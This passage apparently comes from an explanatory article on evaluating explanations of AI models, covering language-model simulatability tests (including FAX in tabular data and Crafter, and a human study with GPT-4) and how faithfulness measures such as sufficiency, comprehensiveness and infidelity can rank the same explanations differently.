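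An evaluator may also make good predictions without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of text classifiers. On several datasets, the language models scored above 0.7 knowing only the task and the category names, and explanations added little. When the researchers hid the category names, the best explanations were ones that simply revealed them.

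Kim and colleagues ran into this problem with tabular data, where random explanations would score about 0.5. A language model without tools scored 0.74, ahead of FAX at 0.70. The researchers then removed each classifier's most important feature and retrained it. FAX scored 0.71 on the new classifiers, while the language model fell to 0.60 in the paper's main table, or 0.68 in its text. In Crafter, the language model without tools scored only 0.14, so general knowledge of the game probably explains little of FAX's result there.

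Kim and colleagues had no human participants, so it is less clear whether people would benefit from FAX. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared people with language models on a similar task, predicting GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised the accuracy of 28 people from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. In the wider test with language models as judges, average gains were about 15 percentage points for the stronger judge and 31 for the weaker one. On the questions people also answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. An improvement measured with a language model may therefore be much smaller for people.

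### When two measures disagree

Even with perfect tests, researchers have to decide what an explanation should get right. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that reasonable measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. The paper covers explanations that score or select the input features of prediction models, but the same choice arises for agents.

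In their example, a model uses four features and gives its prediction a score of 20. One explanation names features 2 and 3 as the important ones, and another names features 3 and 4. Sufficiency is measured by keeping only the named features, and a smaller drop in the score is better. Comprehensiveness is measured by removing the named features, and a larger drop is better.

| Features named | Score with only these features | Drop | Score without these features | Drop |
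|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 13 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 14 | 1 | 19 |

The first explanation scores better on sufficiency, because 13 is less than 14, and the second scores better on comprehensiveness, because 19 is more than 15. Both calculations are correct, but sufficiency tests whether the named features are enough to support the prediction, while comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on them.

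A third measure, infidelity, compares the importance given to each feature with the drop from removing that feature alone. An explanation that ranks features 1 and 2 highest does best on this measure but comes last on the other two. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the word "faithfulness" doesn't determine which measure to use, and that researchers should justify their choice by what the explanation is for.

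They illustrate this with a rejected loan application. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the model's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with room for two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender had recorded credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

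The same choice affects how FAX should test an explanation that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it had wood and stone. The explanation would pass a test of necessity, because removing either material would stop the agent from making the pickaxe. It could still fail a test of sufficiency, because an agent with both materials might first run from a zombie or go to sleep. Testing necessity helps a developer check whether the agent depends on a particular feature, but predicting when it will make a pickaxe requires testing sufficiency.
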